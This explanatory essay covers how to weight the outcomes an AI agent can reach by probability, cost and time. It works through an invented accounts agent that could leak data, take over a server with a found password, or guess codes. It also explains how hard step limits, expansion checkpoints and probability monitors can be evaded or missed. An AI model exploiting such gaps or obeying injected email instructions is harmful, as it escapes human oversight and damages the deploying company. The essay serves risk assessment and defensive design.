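# Weighting an AI agent's reachable outcomes by cost, time and probability

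## Reachable outcomes and what a plain list of them leaves out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It acts through tools, which are functions that send an email, run a command, query a database or move money. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) places the step from predictor to agent at the point where a model goes from answering questions by itself to directing tools. To assess what damage an agent could do, by mistake or because an attacker has taken it over, we need an account of what it could bring about. The simplest account is a list of every outcome the agent can reach with its tools and access. Weighting the list means giving each outcome a number for how much it should count, based on how likely it is, how long it takes and what it costs.

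The length of the list depends largely on the agent's tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which draws on 177,000 published tools, finds that general-purpose tools that act in unconstrained environments, such as one that clicks a computer's mouse, expand an agent's range of action the most. Typed calls are much narrower. Each names one operation and its arguments, so the service behind it can check the caller, reject a malformed request and log the rest, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains. An agent with two such calls, one to read invoices and one to file them, has a short list of reachable outcomes, while an agent with a shell (a command line on a real machine) has a very long one.

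Suppose a company's accounts agent can read and send email, use a shell and make payments. The usual mathematical model for such an agent is a Markov decision process. *Quantitative Verification* (Křetínský, 2021) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a starting distribution and labels on the states. A state is a full description of the modelled part of the world at one moment, including which files exist, what is in the inbox and what the bank balance is. An action is one thing the agent can do in a state, such as a single tool call. The action leads to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, so the past matters only as far as the state records it. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for what the agent does in each situation.

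Single states are too detailed to be of interest on their own. An outcome is a set of states that count as the same result. For example, "the customer list has left the company" covers an enormous number of states, which differ in who received the list, when, and what else happened that day.

### The plain reachable set

Write s₀ for the starting state and Π for the available policies. The plain reachable set is then

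R(s₀) = { outcomes O : for some policy π in Π, the probability that the agent ever enters O from s₀ is above zero }.

The word "ever" in the definition means there is no time limit, and the definition includes no cost. It only requires the probability to be above zero. An agent that can choose any action meets this requirement for an outcome exactly when some finite chain of transitions leads there and every transition has a probability above zero. A transition with probability 0.99 and one with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰ count equally. Finding the set of reachable outcomes therefore means checking which outcomes have a path to them in a graph.

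A plain list of reachable outcomes is appealing largely because it requires no probability estimates, which for agents are hard to get and go out of date with each new model or prompt. It can also be used to prove that an outcome is impossible. If an outcome is not on the list, no policy can reach it with any amount of money or luck, even when an attacker plants instructions in an email and the agent follows them. A success rate from well-behaved test runs doesn't provide that assurance, because in an attack the attacker chooses the policy. The plain list belongs to the older style of program verification, which Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe as checking yes-or-no properties, such as whether two threads ever hold the same lock at once. They contrast this style with quantitative methods that include probability and time.

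Computer security researchers developed a similar idea separately. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs it may interact with. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the file. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file even though he lacks permission.

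Alan Karp gave a more everyday example in Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list thread about the words "permission" and "authority". Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a company's home page. But the server shows the file's contents to anyone who requests the page, so someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp also pointed out that authority depends on how the other program, here the server, behaves, so it can change while every permission stays the same.

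The accounts agent has permission to use email, the shell and payments. Its authority also includes whatever the bank, its email recipients and every program on the machine will do in response. The plain reachable set is an attempt to write that authority down. Authority is harder to trace with language models than with older software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that planning steps, retrieved documents and delegation to sub-agents can all separate a tool call from the original request, so knowing which credential the agent used does not establish whose authority it exercised.

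Miller and Shapiro write that in general nobody can predict whether Bob will one day gain access, but a conservative bound can give a reliable "no" or else a "maybe". The crudest bound uses only the graph of permissions and in effect assumes that every program is hostile. Knowing how some of the programs behave gives a tighter bound. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and these bounds in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

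Two Unix commands can copy the same file but need different levels of access. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names. Because the user might name any file, the program has to run with access to all of the user's files. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens the two files and passes only those to the second program, which needs no other access. The worst-case list for "cp" therefore includes the loss of every file the user owns. The list for "cat" contains only the two files if the system enforces that limit, which Miller and Shapiro say ordinary systems do not. An agent with an ordinary shell, like "cp", runs with access to all of the user's files.

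Writers on AI have since made similar distinctions. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues define a system's "reachable capabilities" as the behaviours available to it now, plus those that would become available after it gained any further access it can get from its current position. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has six-digit addition as a reachable capability, because it can find a calculator. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, and treat power as what matters.

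### Where the plain set breaks down

The trouble lies in the "maybe". For an agent that runs on a language model and can execute code, almost everything is a maybe.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero, so softmax never gives any word a probability of zero, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) observes. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is never zero either. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model gives some probability even to non-standard ways of splitting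 text into tokens, which can never occur in training data, however large the corpus. A short phrase like "Hello, world" has one standard split and hundreds of non-standard ones.

Adding the shell lets the model run the programs it writes. Suppose a program that breaks into the payroll system is 2,000 tokens long, and the model is so bad at writing it that each correct token has a one-in-a-million chance. The model then produces the whole program with probability 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰. Because that is above zero, the set of reachable outcomes includes the break-in, along with the effects of every other program that fits within the model's output limit.

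Secrets are no obstacle in a plain set of reachable outcomes either. Miller and Shapiro say that access to data is limited by knowledge rather than by permission: if Alice can figure out which number she wants, be it 3 or somebody's private key, she can have it. A random text generator has some probability above zero of producing any number, so the plain set includes outcomes that passwords and keys are meant to prevent. Much of a company's access graph depends on those secrets. Miller and Shapiro do allow for this in passing, since their model lets Bob act only within what he may "feasibly know or compute". The word "feasibly" excludes secrets that would take too much effort to find.

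The set of reachable outcomes cannot rank two agents. A small model that writes broken code and the best model on the market have the same set if they are given the same shell and output limit. If Π contains every conceivable rule for choosing actions, this is true with or without softmax, because the set depends only on the agent's access. If Π contains only what one particular model might do, softmax adds back nearly all of the excluded behaviour, because it gives every token a nonzero probability.

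Developers can give many strings a probability of zero by having the model sample only from, say, its forty most likely tokens, or always take the top one. But whether an outcome counts as reachable then depends on whether some token ranked fortieth or forty-first, and a change of prompt can reverse that. Such a cut-off is already a crude weighting by likelihood, applied one token at a time. Sharkey and colleagues instead exclude random behaviour from their definition and count only behaviours that could be useful to the system or a user. This doesn't settle whether to count an attack that a half-competent model succeeds at once in a thousand tries, because the attack is useful to an attacker but also partly luck. Capping the number of steps is not enough by itself either, since the horizon-limited reach in *AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) still includes any sequence of external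 actions with a probability above zero.

A plain list of reachable outcomes is still useful for comparing grants of access, though it can't compare the agents that hold them. If an agent loses the payment tool, the shell and every indirect route to the bank, "the agent has moved money" drops off the list whether the model is weak or strong. But most deployed agents are useful because they have broad tools, and for them the method rules out very few outcomes.

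### Four outcomes for one agent

Four things the accounts agent might do show what the list leaves out. The figures are invented, and each is for the best route the agent has.

| Outcome | What it takes | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Most that one attempt costs | Longest that one attempt takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Emails out the customer list | 1 call | 0.99 | a few cents | a few seconds |
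| B. Takes over an internal server | 32 steps, each with an 80% chance | about 0.0008 | $16 | 64 minutes |
| C. Guesses a 30-bit recovery code | 1 guess | 1 in 1,073,741,824 | $0.00001 | 1 millisecond |
| D. Wins a billion coin flips in a row | 1,000,000,000 flips | 1 in 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | $10,000 | 11.6 days |

Outcome B costs $0.50 and two minutes a step. Its chance of success comes from the rule that k independent steps, each with probability p, all succeed with probability pᵏ. Here that is 0.8³², or about one in 1,260. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives the same rule for an agent that has to succeed k times running, and warns that correlated failures or a changing environment can make matters worse. (Correlation can help as well: an agent that has understood the server's set-up at step 3 probably still understands it at step 20.)

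In outcome C, the code should be modeled as a random draw, because a policy can depend only on what the agent has observed, and the agent has not seen the code. Any single guess then has the same one in 2³⁰ chance of being correct. If the code were treated as fixed, some policy would type the correct code straight away and succeed every time.

Outcome D is a deliberately absurd case. Each flip costs as much and takes as long as one guess in C. The probability of D, written as a decimal, has about 301 million zeros after the point. The plain reachable set includes all four outcomes and does not distinguish between them.

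### Reach probability

What separates the four is how much probability a given amount of money and time can buy. For an outcome O, a budget b and a time limit t, define

F(b, t) is the highest probability, over the policies in Π, that the agent enters O within time t while spending at most b.

Engineers already ask questions of this form about other machines. Kwiatkowska and Parker's example is a requirement that an airbag's maximum probability of failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds be no more than one in a million. F adds a budget to the time limit. F never falls when b or t grows, because an agent with more money or time can leave the extra unused. F also determines the plain reachable set, which contains every outcome for which F(b, t) is above zero at some finite b and t, however large.

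If the accounts agent has $10 and a day, F is at least 0.99 for A. It is exactly zero for B, because all 32 steps together cost $16. For C it is small but positive, and repeated guessing raises it. For D it is also zero, because even a perfect run of heads would cost $10,000. The $10 limit therefore removes B and D from the list, but B is the server takeover, which the company should worry about, and a budget of $16 would put it back on the list.

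Each way of weighting the list uses F differently. A time limit fixes t and leaves spending b unlimited. A probability threshold keeps only the outcomes for which F exceeds a chosen level. A cost weighting finds the smallest b at which F reaches a set value, such as one half. Other weightings add up F, either over time, with later arrivals counting for less, or over outcomes, with each weighted by the harm it would do.

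All of this depends on which policies Π includes. A worst-case proof can sensibly include every conceivable policy, but F for outcome B would then describe the best intruder imaginable, limited only by the tools. For F to describe a particular agent, Π must include only the policies that the agent's own model can carry out with the prompts and supporting software that people might realistically give it. Testers try only some of those policies, so the success rate they measure is, sampling error aside, a lower bound on F, and a better prompt may raise the measured rate.

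## Limits on steps and elapsed time

The simplest way to shorten the plain list is to allow the agent only a certain number of actions. Start from the present state and add every state one action away. Then add every state one action away from any of those, and repeat H times. If R₀ contains only the starting state s₀, the rule is

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ { s′ : some action leads from a state in Rₖ to s′ with probability above zero }.

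An outcome is reachable within H steps if at least one of its states is in the set after H rounds. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the usual formal version, the set of all paths that enter a target set within k steps.

A much simpler accounts agent, for example, can start by emailing out the customer list, which ends the run, or by searching old email and finding a server administrator's password. The password lets it log in to the server, where it can change the payroll or wipe the backups.

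| Limit H | States that this round adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start |
| 1 | Customer list emailed out; password found |
| 2 | Logged in as administrator |
| 3 | Payroll changed; backups wiped |
| 4 | None |

A limit of 3 therefore gives the same list as no limit. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) calls this number the completeness threshold, which is the length of the longest of the shortest paths to each reachable state. If H is below the threshold, a proof that nothing bad happens within H steps covers only those steps, and *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) warns against simply extending it to the whole system. For the four outcomes A to D, the threshold is at least a billion, because D needs a billion coin flips.

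The same procedure gives probabilities if we keep count of the steps left. Let Vₖ(s) be the best chance of entering outcome O from state s within k steps. It is 1 if s is already in O, and 0 if s is outside O and no steps remain. Otherwise

Vₖ(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) adds a step counter in this way. After H rounds, the value at s₀ is the reach probability F with an unlimited budget and a time limit of H steps.

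The best action can depend on how many steps the agent has left. Suppose an agent can get into a server in two ways. An exploit (an attack on a software flaw) takes one step and works 10% of the time, and the agent can retry it. A careful route takes three steps and works 80% of the time. With two steps left, the agent should try the exploit twice, for a 19% chance of getting in, but with three it should take the careful route. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) has a similar case, in which the best policy keeps trying one action until the allowance is nearly gone and then switches to another.

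A step limit also leaves out the probability of reaching an outcome after the limit. An agent that retried the exploit forever would eventually get in with probability 1, but there is an 81% chance that this would take more than two steps. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) also separates the probability of reaching a goal within a step limit from the probability of reaching it later, and computes bounds on the later part.

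### Horizon-limited reach

Romanchuk and Bondar apply a step limit to AI agents. They model a deployment as an institution that affects the outside world through eight channels: the network, shared files, code execution, money, software deployment, communication, starting new agents and making new connections. Their horizon-limited reach from a state s is

Reach_H(s) = { channel sequences of length at most H that some permitted strategy produces from s with probability above zero }.

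H counts transitions between states, so the definition contains no seconds or days.

Like the plain reachable set, it ignores how likely each sequence is, and the four outcomes show how much that matters. A limit of ten steps keeps A, the customer-list leak, and removes D. But it also keeps C, the guessed code, and removes B, the far likelier server takeover. Raising the limit to 32 brings B back, and C stays on the list throughout. Step limits rank outcomes by the length of the route, and a short route can be hopeless. (Romanchuk and Bondar also define a risk-weighted sum over the same horizon, which does use probabilities.)

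### Discounting distance

Instead of cutting the list off at H, one can let outcomes count for less the further away they are. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, did this to measure the side effects of an agent's actions. Write D(x, y) for the discounted reachability of state y from state x:

D(x, y) = the maximum, over policies, of the expected value of γᴺ.

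Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and 0 < γ ≤ 1. If the agent never reaches y, the contribution is zero. The recursion resembles the one for a step limit, but it multiplies by γ at each step instead of counting down the remaining steps.

When every move has only one possible result, a state d steps away counts as γᵈ. With γ = 0.99, a state one step away counts as 0.99, one 32 steps away as 0.725, and one 1,000 steps away as about 0.00004. With γ = 1, D is the highest probability of ever reaching the state.

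The discount can be read as a 1% chance after each step that somebody switches the agent off. γᴺ is then the probability that the agent is still running after N steps. On this reading, a discount is a hard limit that takes effect at a random step, on average after about 100 steps.

Relative reachability uses D to compare the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. It averages the loss in reachability over all states, counting gains as zero. Krakovna and colleagues needed the average because simpler measures could not distinguish small damage from large. In one of their test environments, an agent has to move a box that blocks its way. It can push the box sideways, which leaves the box movable, or into a corner, where it gets stuck. A measure based only on whether the agent can restore the original state gives both moves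 the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalises the corner more because many more states become unreachable.

"Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability" reports experiments with the discount factor γ set to 0.99 and to 1, and in one environment the choice changed what the agent did. The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Its behavior was compared with a baseline in which it did nothing and the vase broke. With γ = 0.99, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, whereas with γ = 1 it left the vase off. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty without a discount. With a discount, even a reversible change can be penalized because it puts some states more steps away, which gave the agent a reason to put the vase back. The environment was a small grid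 world, and using a baseline that restarts at each step removed the problem for both values of γ.

The discount works better for delayed harm. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks later. An earlier measure by Turner and colleagues compared the two possible futures at a single later moment, so it missed any breakage after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues sum the comparison over all later moments, multiplying the weight by γ each time, so a late breakage still counts, but less than an early one.

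A hard limit gives full weight to an outcome at step H and none to the same outcome at step H + 1, so an attacker who knows the limit can time the outcome to fall just after it. But a hard limit also lets an analyst prove that an outcome can't be reached within H steps, which a discount doesn't allow because its weight γᵈ never reaches zero.

Discounting can also give far too little weight to the outcomes of long tasks. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a group of research agents that answered 73.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The longest chain of steps for each question averaged 244 steps. At γ = 0.99, a state 244 certain steps away gets only 0.086 of its undiscounted weight. A γ that looked cautious in a grid world would therefore give very little weight to work that current agents do routinely.

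Discounted reachability puts the accounts agent's four outcomes in a sensible order. For a single attempt it gives about 0.98 for A, 0.0006 for B, one in a billion for C and practically nothing for D. But nearly all of the difference between these values comes from the outcomes' probabilities. The discount only lowers B from 0.0008 to 0.0006.

Both methods also depend on what counts as a step. An agent with a shell can put 32 commands into one script and run it with a single call. If the agent doesn't need to make decisions between commands, a 32-step route becomes a one-step route, although the agent does the same things to the server.

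### Which clock to use

Steps are only one way to measure t. A company might care about wall-clock time, or about how soon its own staff would notice. These measures can differ greatly and are easy to confuse.

Anthropic has published wall-clock times for Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn (one stretch of work by the agent) lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A time limit based on the median would exclude the turns long enough for an agent to do something complicated.

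The time a skilled human needs for a task is a measure of its difficulty. The testing organisation METR uses this measure for its time horizon, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon is not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A company that expects a "four-hour task" to give it four hours' warning will therefore usually have much less.

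The elapsed time that matters most for damage is probably how long people take to notice and respond. In the investigations that the security firm Mandiant covers in *M-Trends 2026*, organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves 52% of the time in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. The median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes mostly to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. These figures cover intrusions in general, so they are only a rough guide to how fast a company would notice its own AI agent misbehaving.

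Fourteen days, the typical detection time, is a very loose limit for software and would not remove any of the four outcomes. At two minutes a step, the accounts agent could take 10,080 steps in that time, and one attempt at the server takeover needs only 32. The billion coin flips of outcome D would also fit, since they take 11.6 days. Faster detection would help against B, which takes 64 minutes, but hardly against A, which takes seconds. Mandiant reports that the group that breaks in sometimes hands over to a second group in under 30 seconds, so an alert that looks minor can become serious before anyone has read it.

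### Parallel copies

Running several agents at once shortens the elapsed time, usually without reducing the total work. Suppose a main agent takes 8 steps and starts three sub-agents at once, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 60 steps, but the main agent waits only for the slowest sub-agent, so the longest chain is 8 + 30 = 38 steps. Wu and colleagues divide the total by the longest chain to get a speedup, here 1.58. A fourth sub-agent that took 30 steps would raise the total to 90 and leave the chain at 38, so the speedup would rise to 2.37 even if that sub-agent found nothing useful.

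Across the five systems whose sub-agents were compared on BrowseComp, the speedup ranged from 1.39 to 1.71. This speedup is measured in steps, so it doesn't account for slow tools or the time agents spend communicating.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues at Stanford (2026) had agents build the processor, graphics and audio for a retro games console. One agent took 27.0 minutes, two took 20.9 and four took 7.5. Four agents running for 7.5 minutes use up to 30 minutes of agent time in total, slightly more than the single agent needed. But on ten long tasks, OpenAI's coding agent Codex finished 1.34 times as fast when it used its own sub-agents, at 2.9 times the cost.

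In a counter-example from the same experiments, two agents running Claude Opus 5.5 shared a log of their findings and a list of tasks, and cut the average time from 131 minutes to 65. Together they cost $17.91 a task, against $20.31 for one agent alone. Agents that can see each other's dead ends can skip them, so total work sometimes falls. This requires good coordination. When Mao and colleagues removed any one of three coordination features, two agents ran at between 0.82 and 1.09 times the speed of one. *SquidAgent* (2026) attributes such poor speedups to the extra work of each agent rediscovering the same background and of fixing conflicts between their results.

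Parallel copies help an attacker more with some outcomes than with others. Trying all 2³⁰ recovery codes for outcome C at one millisecond each takes one copy about 12.4 days. A thousand copies need 18 minutes, if the service accepts guesses at that rate. The number of guesses and the bill of about $10,700 stay the same. In the server takeover, each step builds on the one before, so a thousand copies can't finish a single attempt faster. METR makes the same distinction when it says that 1,000 separate one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task. A wall-clock limit is therefore weak protection against any outcome whose work splits into independent pieces, unless it is combined with a limit on the number of copies or on total spending.

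### Moves that enlarge later reach

The main objection to any short limit is that an agent can use the permitted period to get into a better position. In the simple graph, a limit of 2 leaves out the payroll and the backups, but after the agent uses one step to find the password, a limit of 2 from its new state covers both. Nothing outside the company has changed yet, and a reviewer who looked only for harm within two steps of the start would have approved that step. New tools, money and accounts can all have this effect, so an assessment with a short limit is most likely to leave out the moves that matter most.

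Romanchuk and Bondar reply that the expansion should count as an event. In their example, an agent installs a payment connector and attaches a credential that allows it to deploy software, but makes no outside call. Many companies would treat this as routine configuration. Under Romanchuk and Bondar's rules, a checkpoint must allow, reject or quarantine the change, and must record the decision before the change can take effect.

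There are two kinds of expansion. A structural expansion is any change in the agent's capabilities, its tools, the set of running agents or the links between them. A policy expansion is a change to the rules alone that makes Reach_H strictly larger.

The structural test works well for tools. It does not use H, so it detects a new payment connector even if the first harmful payment is 10,000 steps away.

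The two tests are weaker at detecting expansions that come from money or knowledge. The structural test does not include the budget, and the policy test applies only when the budget is unchanged. If somebody raises the accounts agent's budget from $10 to $16, the server takeover comes within reach, but neither test detects an expansion. Money that the agent obtained from outside would probably count as an ordinary external effect. Finding a password does not change the agent's list of tools or its granted permissions. In the simple graph, the structural test might respond only when the agent logs in, and by then the payroll is one step away.

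The policy test compares what is reachable within the same H steps before and after a rule change, so it misses effects that appear later. Suppose a new rule lets the agent pay suppliers once it has verified them, and verification takes 20 steps. With H = 10, the two sets are identical. The sets also contain only the names of channels, so raising a payment limit from $100 to $1 million adds nothing. An agent that can use all eight channels in any order can already produce all of the roughly 1.2 billion possible sequences of up to ten steps, and no new rule can enlarge that set. Romanchuk and Bondar expect users to divide the channels more finely, which would fix the payment example but not the 20-step delay. Their numerical score for growth in risk uses the same H, so it also misses late effects.

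The structural test is deliberately over-sensitive. It responds to any difference, including the removal of a tool, and to every sub-agent that starts or stops, since that changes the set of running agents. The design leaves the filtering to whoever runs the system. In a model of the resulting queue, if 50 events arrive each day and reviewers can handle 40, then 300 are waiting after 30 days, and the payment connector may be one of them.

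Counting expansions as events identifies the right kind of move, but someone still has to judge how much each one matters by working out what the agent could reach from its new state, with its new budget and a limit long enough to include the benefit. A company can reduce this work by deciding in advance which expansions an agent may request. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes such an agent. Its controller can predict that a task needs another permission, but it can request only permissions from a set that someone outside the agent has fixed. The evaluation provides little evidence of how much safety this adds, because the same enforcement layer blocked forbidden actions for all the agents compared.

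## The probability of reaching an outcome

A step limit can keep the guessed recovery code on the accounts agent's list of reachable outcomes while removing the server takeover, which is much more likely. Weighting by probability corrects this by ranking the takeover higher. But "the probability that the agent takes over the server" can mean either how often a policy designed to take it over would succeed or how often the agent will do so in ordinary use. With the same tools and the same server, these two probabilities can differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

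### The highest probability that any policy achieves

The maximal reach probability of an outcome is the highest probability of ever reaching it under any available policy. F(b, t) approaches this value as the budget and the time limit grow without bound.

A four-state version of the accounts agent is small enough to work through by hand. In Start, the agent has only its ordinary access. In Password, it has found an administrator's password. In Server, it has carried out the takeover. Ended covers every run that finishes without a takeover, whether the agent completed its job or somebody locked it out. The figures are again invented.

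| State | Action | To Server | To Password | Back to Start | To Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Run an exploit | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Start | Search old email | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Start | Finish the job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Password | Log in to the server | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Password | Finish the job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The standard method is value iteration, which repeats the step-limit recursion until the values settle instead of for a fixed number of rounds. Server has the value 1 throughout, and every other state starts at 0 and gets the value of its best action in each round.

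In round 1, the exploit is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Searching email is worth 0 because it leads only to states that still have the value 0. Start therefore gets 0.3, and Password gets 0.8 from logging in. In round 2, searching email is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52, which is more than the exploit's 0.3, so Start rises to 0.52. In round 3, Start rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.608. The next three rounds give 0.643, 0.657 and 0.663. Start's value approaches 2/3, the solution of v = 0.4 + 0.4v.

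Each round closes 60% of the remaining gap, so ten rounds are plenty. If the search nearly always returned the agent to Start, the values would rise so slowly that they might seem to have settled while they were still far too low.

Without a step limit, the agent doesn't need to track how many steps are left. As *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* notes, at least one optimal policy then always takes the same action in a given state. In the example, that policy searches until it finds the password and then logs in. Fixing such a policy removes the agent's choices and leaves a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state.

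Engineers write requirements about such probabilities in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. The formula

P<0.01 [ eventually Server ]

means that the probability of ever reaching Server is below 1%. (PCTL tools abbreviate "eventually" to F, which has nothing to do with F(b, t).) For a model in which the agent still has choices, the requirement must hold under every policy, so the maximal reach probability has to be below 1%. The accounts agent fails, with 67%. Writing "=?" in place of "<0.01" asks the tool for the number itself. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, suggest a requirement of this kind for a language-model agent: the probability that it accesses data without authenticating first must be less than 0.01.

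### What the agent could do and what it does

Now suppose that nobody is trying to take over the server. From Start, the agent finishes its job 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it searches old email for a lost invoice. It never runs the exploit. When it comes across a password, it tries it in one case out of a thousand and otherwise gets on with its work. The probability v of a takeover then satisfies

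v = 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.4v),

which gives about 0.000004, or four in a million. The best policy succeeds 166,000 times as often, although the tools, the password and the server's defences are the same in both calculations.

The maximum probability of 67% applies when someone is trying to cause the outcome, such as an attacker whose email contains instructions that the agent obeys. The actual frequency of four in a million applies to accidents. A company can't use the frequency to show that the agent is safe from attack, and a critic can't use the maximum to predict how often the agent will go wrong by itself. Many real attacks probably have a chance of success between these two figures, because an attacker who can only send emails influences the agent's choices without fully controlling them.

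The actual frequency also depends on what people ask the agent to do. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, even without hostile intent, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A frequency measured on one company's invoices may therefore be badly wrong for another's.

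Red teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model fail, mostly provides evidence about the maximum. A successful attack shows that some policy or input works, but not how often the failure would occur otherwise. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the testers have deliberately moved towards the inputs that cause it. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence still, since the testers may have tried the wrong inputs.

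### Learning the frequency from runs

The four-state example gave the probabilities, but the developer of a real agent has to estimate them. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats building an explicit model of a language-model agent as infeasible, because natural language makes the number of states effectively infinite, and uses statistical sampling instead. The simplest method is to run the agent many times and count the runs that end badly. But this gives only one estimate for the whole run, so developers can't use it to warn of a bad ending halfway through. A few researchers have therefore tried to build small models with very coarse states.

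*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) builds a Markov chain for a monitor that intervenes before something goes wrong. A developer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state, so three facts give at most eight states. ProbGuard then counts how often each state follows each other state in recorded runs. For example, 31 of the 184 transitions out of "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", or about 17%. The chain has no choices left in it because the counts already reflect the agent's habits. It therefore estimates how often the agent actually reaches an outcome and contains no information about what an attacker could achieve.

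A transition that never occurred in the recorded runs may still be possible, so for the household agent, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition the developer has not ruled out. This is sensible for a monitor but gives crude estimates for rare outcomes. After 30 visits to a state with three permitted successors, a transition that never happened gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%, even if its true probability is one in a million.

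While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. For example, if the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the model might give a 0.86 probability of staying safe. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent gets a warning that names the rule and the risky transition, and it can turn the stove off before leaving.

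Given enough runs, the probability from ProbGuard's model is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving models need 185 to 1,016, but only under a weaker guarantee that treats unobserved transitions as impossible. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to their results. Even with enough runs, an error of ten percentage points is too large to show that a risk is below 1%.

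More runs would not correct errors caused by a bad choice of states either. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. This assumption fails if the agent remembers an instruction from twenty steps ago and none of the yes-or-no facts records it. The error bound does not account for the resulting mistake.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor, ProbGuard, on simulated driving and on household tasks. The driver was Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead. But in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of those only 0.01 seconds. The false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7,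 where the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead. Since a monitor that raises an alarm on every safe drive is of little use, 15.84 seconds is the fairer figure for the longest warning.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Without the monitor, 40.63% of its runs were unsafe and it completed 59.38% of its tasks. Stopping it whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.60%, but it then completed only 10.42% of tasks. Warning it at the same threshold worked better overall, with 14.07% of runs unsafe and 47.74% of tasks completed. So even a rough probability model built from 30 runs can be good enough to act on when the bad outcome happens in four runs out of ten, a far higher rate than four in a million.

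*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes software that monitors an agent at work and learns a Markov decision process, which keeps the agent's choices separate from their results. The software updates the probabilities after each action. A standard checking program called Storm then computes quantities such as the maximum probability of success or the minimum expected number of cycles to finish. Koohestani applied the software to RepairAgent, which fixes bugs in code. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, RepairAgent searched the code base 75% of the time and looked for similar function calls 25% of the time. The system is a proof of concept. Koohestani did not report testing the probabilities' accuracy, and a developer still has to define the states by hand.

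A maximum computed from a learned model can also be far too low, because the model contains only actions that the agent has already tried. In a thousand ordinary runs, the accounts agent would find the password about five times and would almost certainly never use it. The learned model would then contain no login action and no exploit, and the maximum probability of a takeover computed from it would be zero instead of 2/3.

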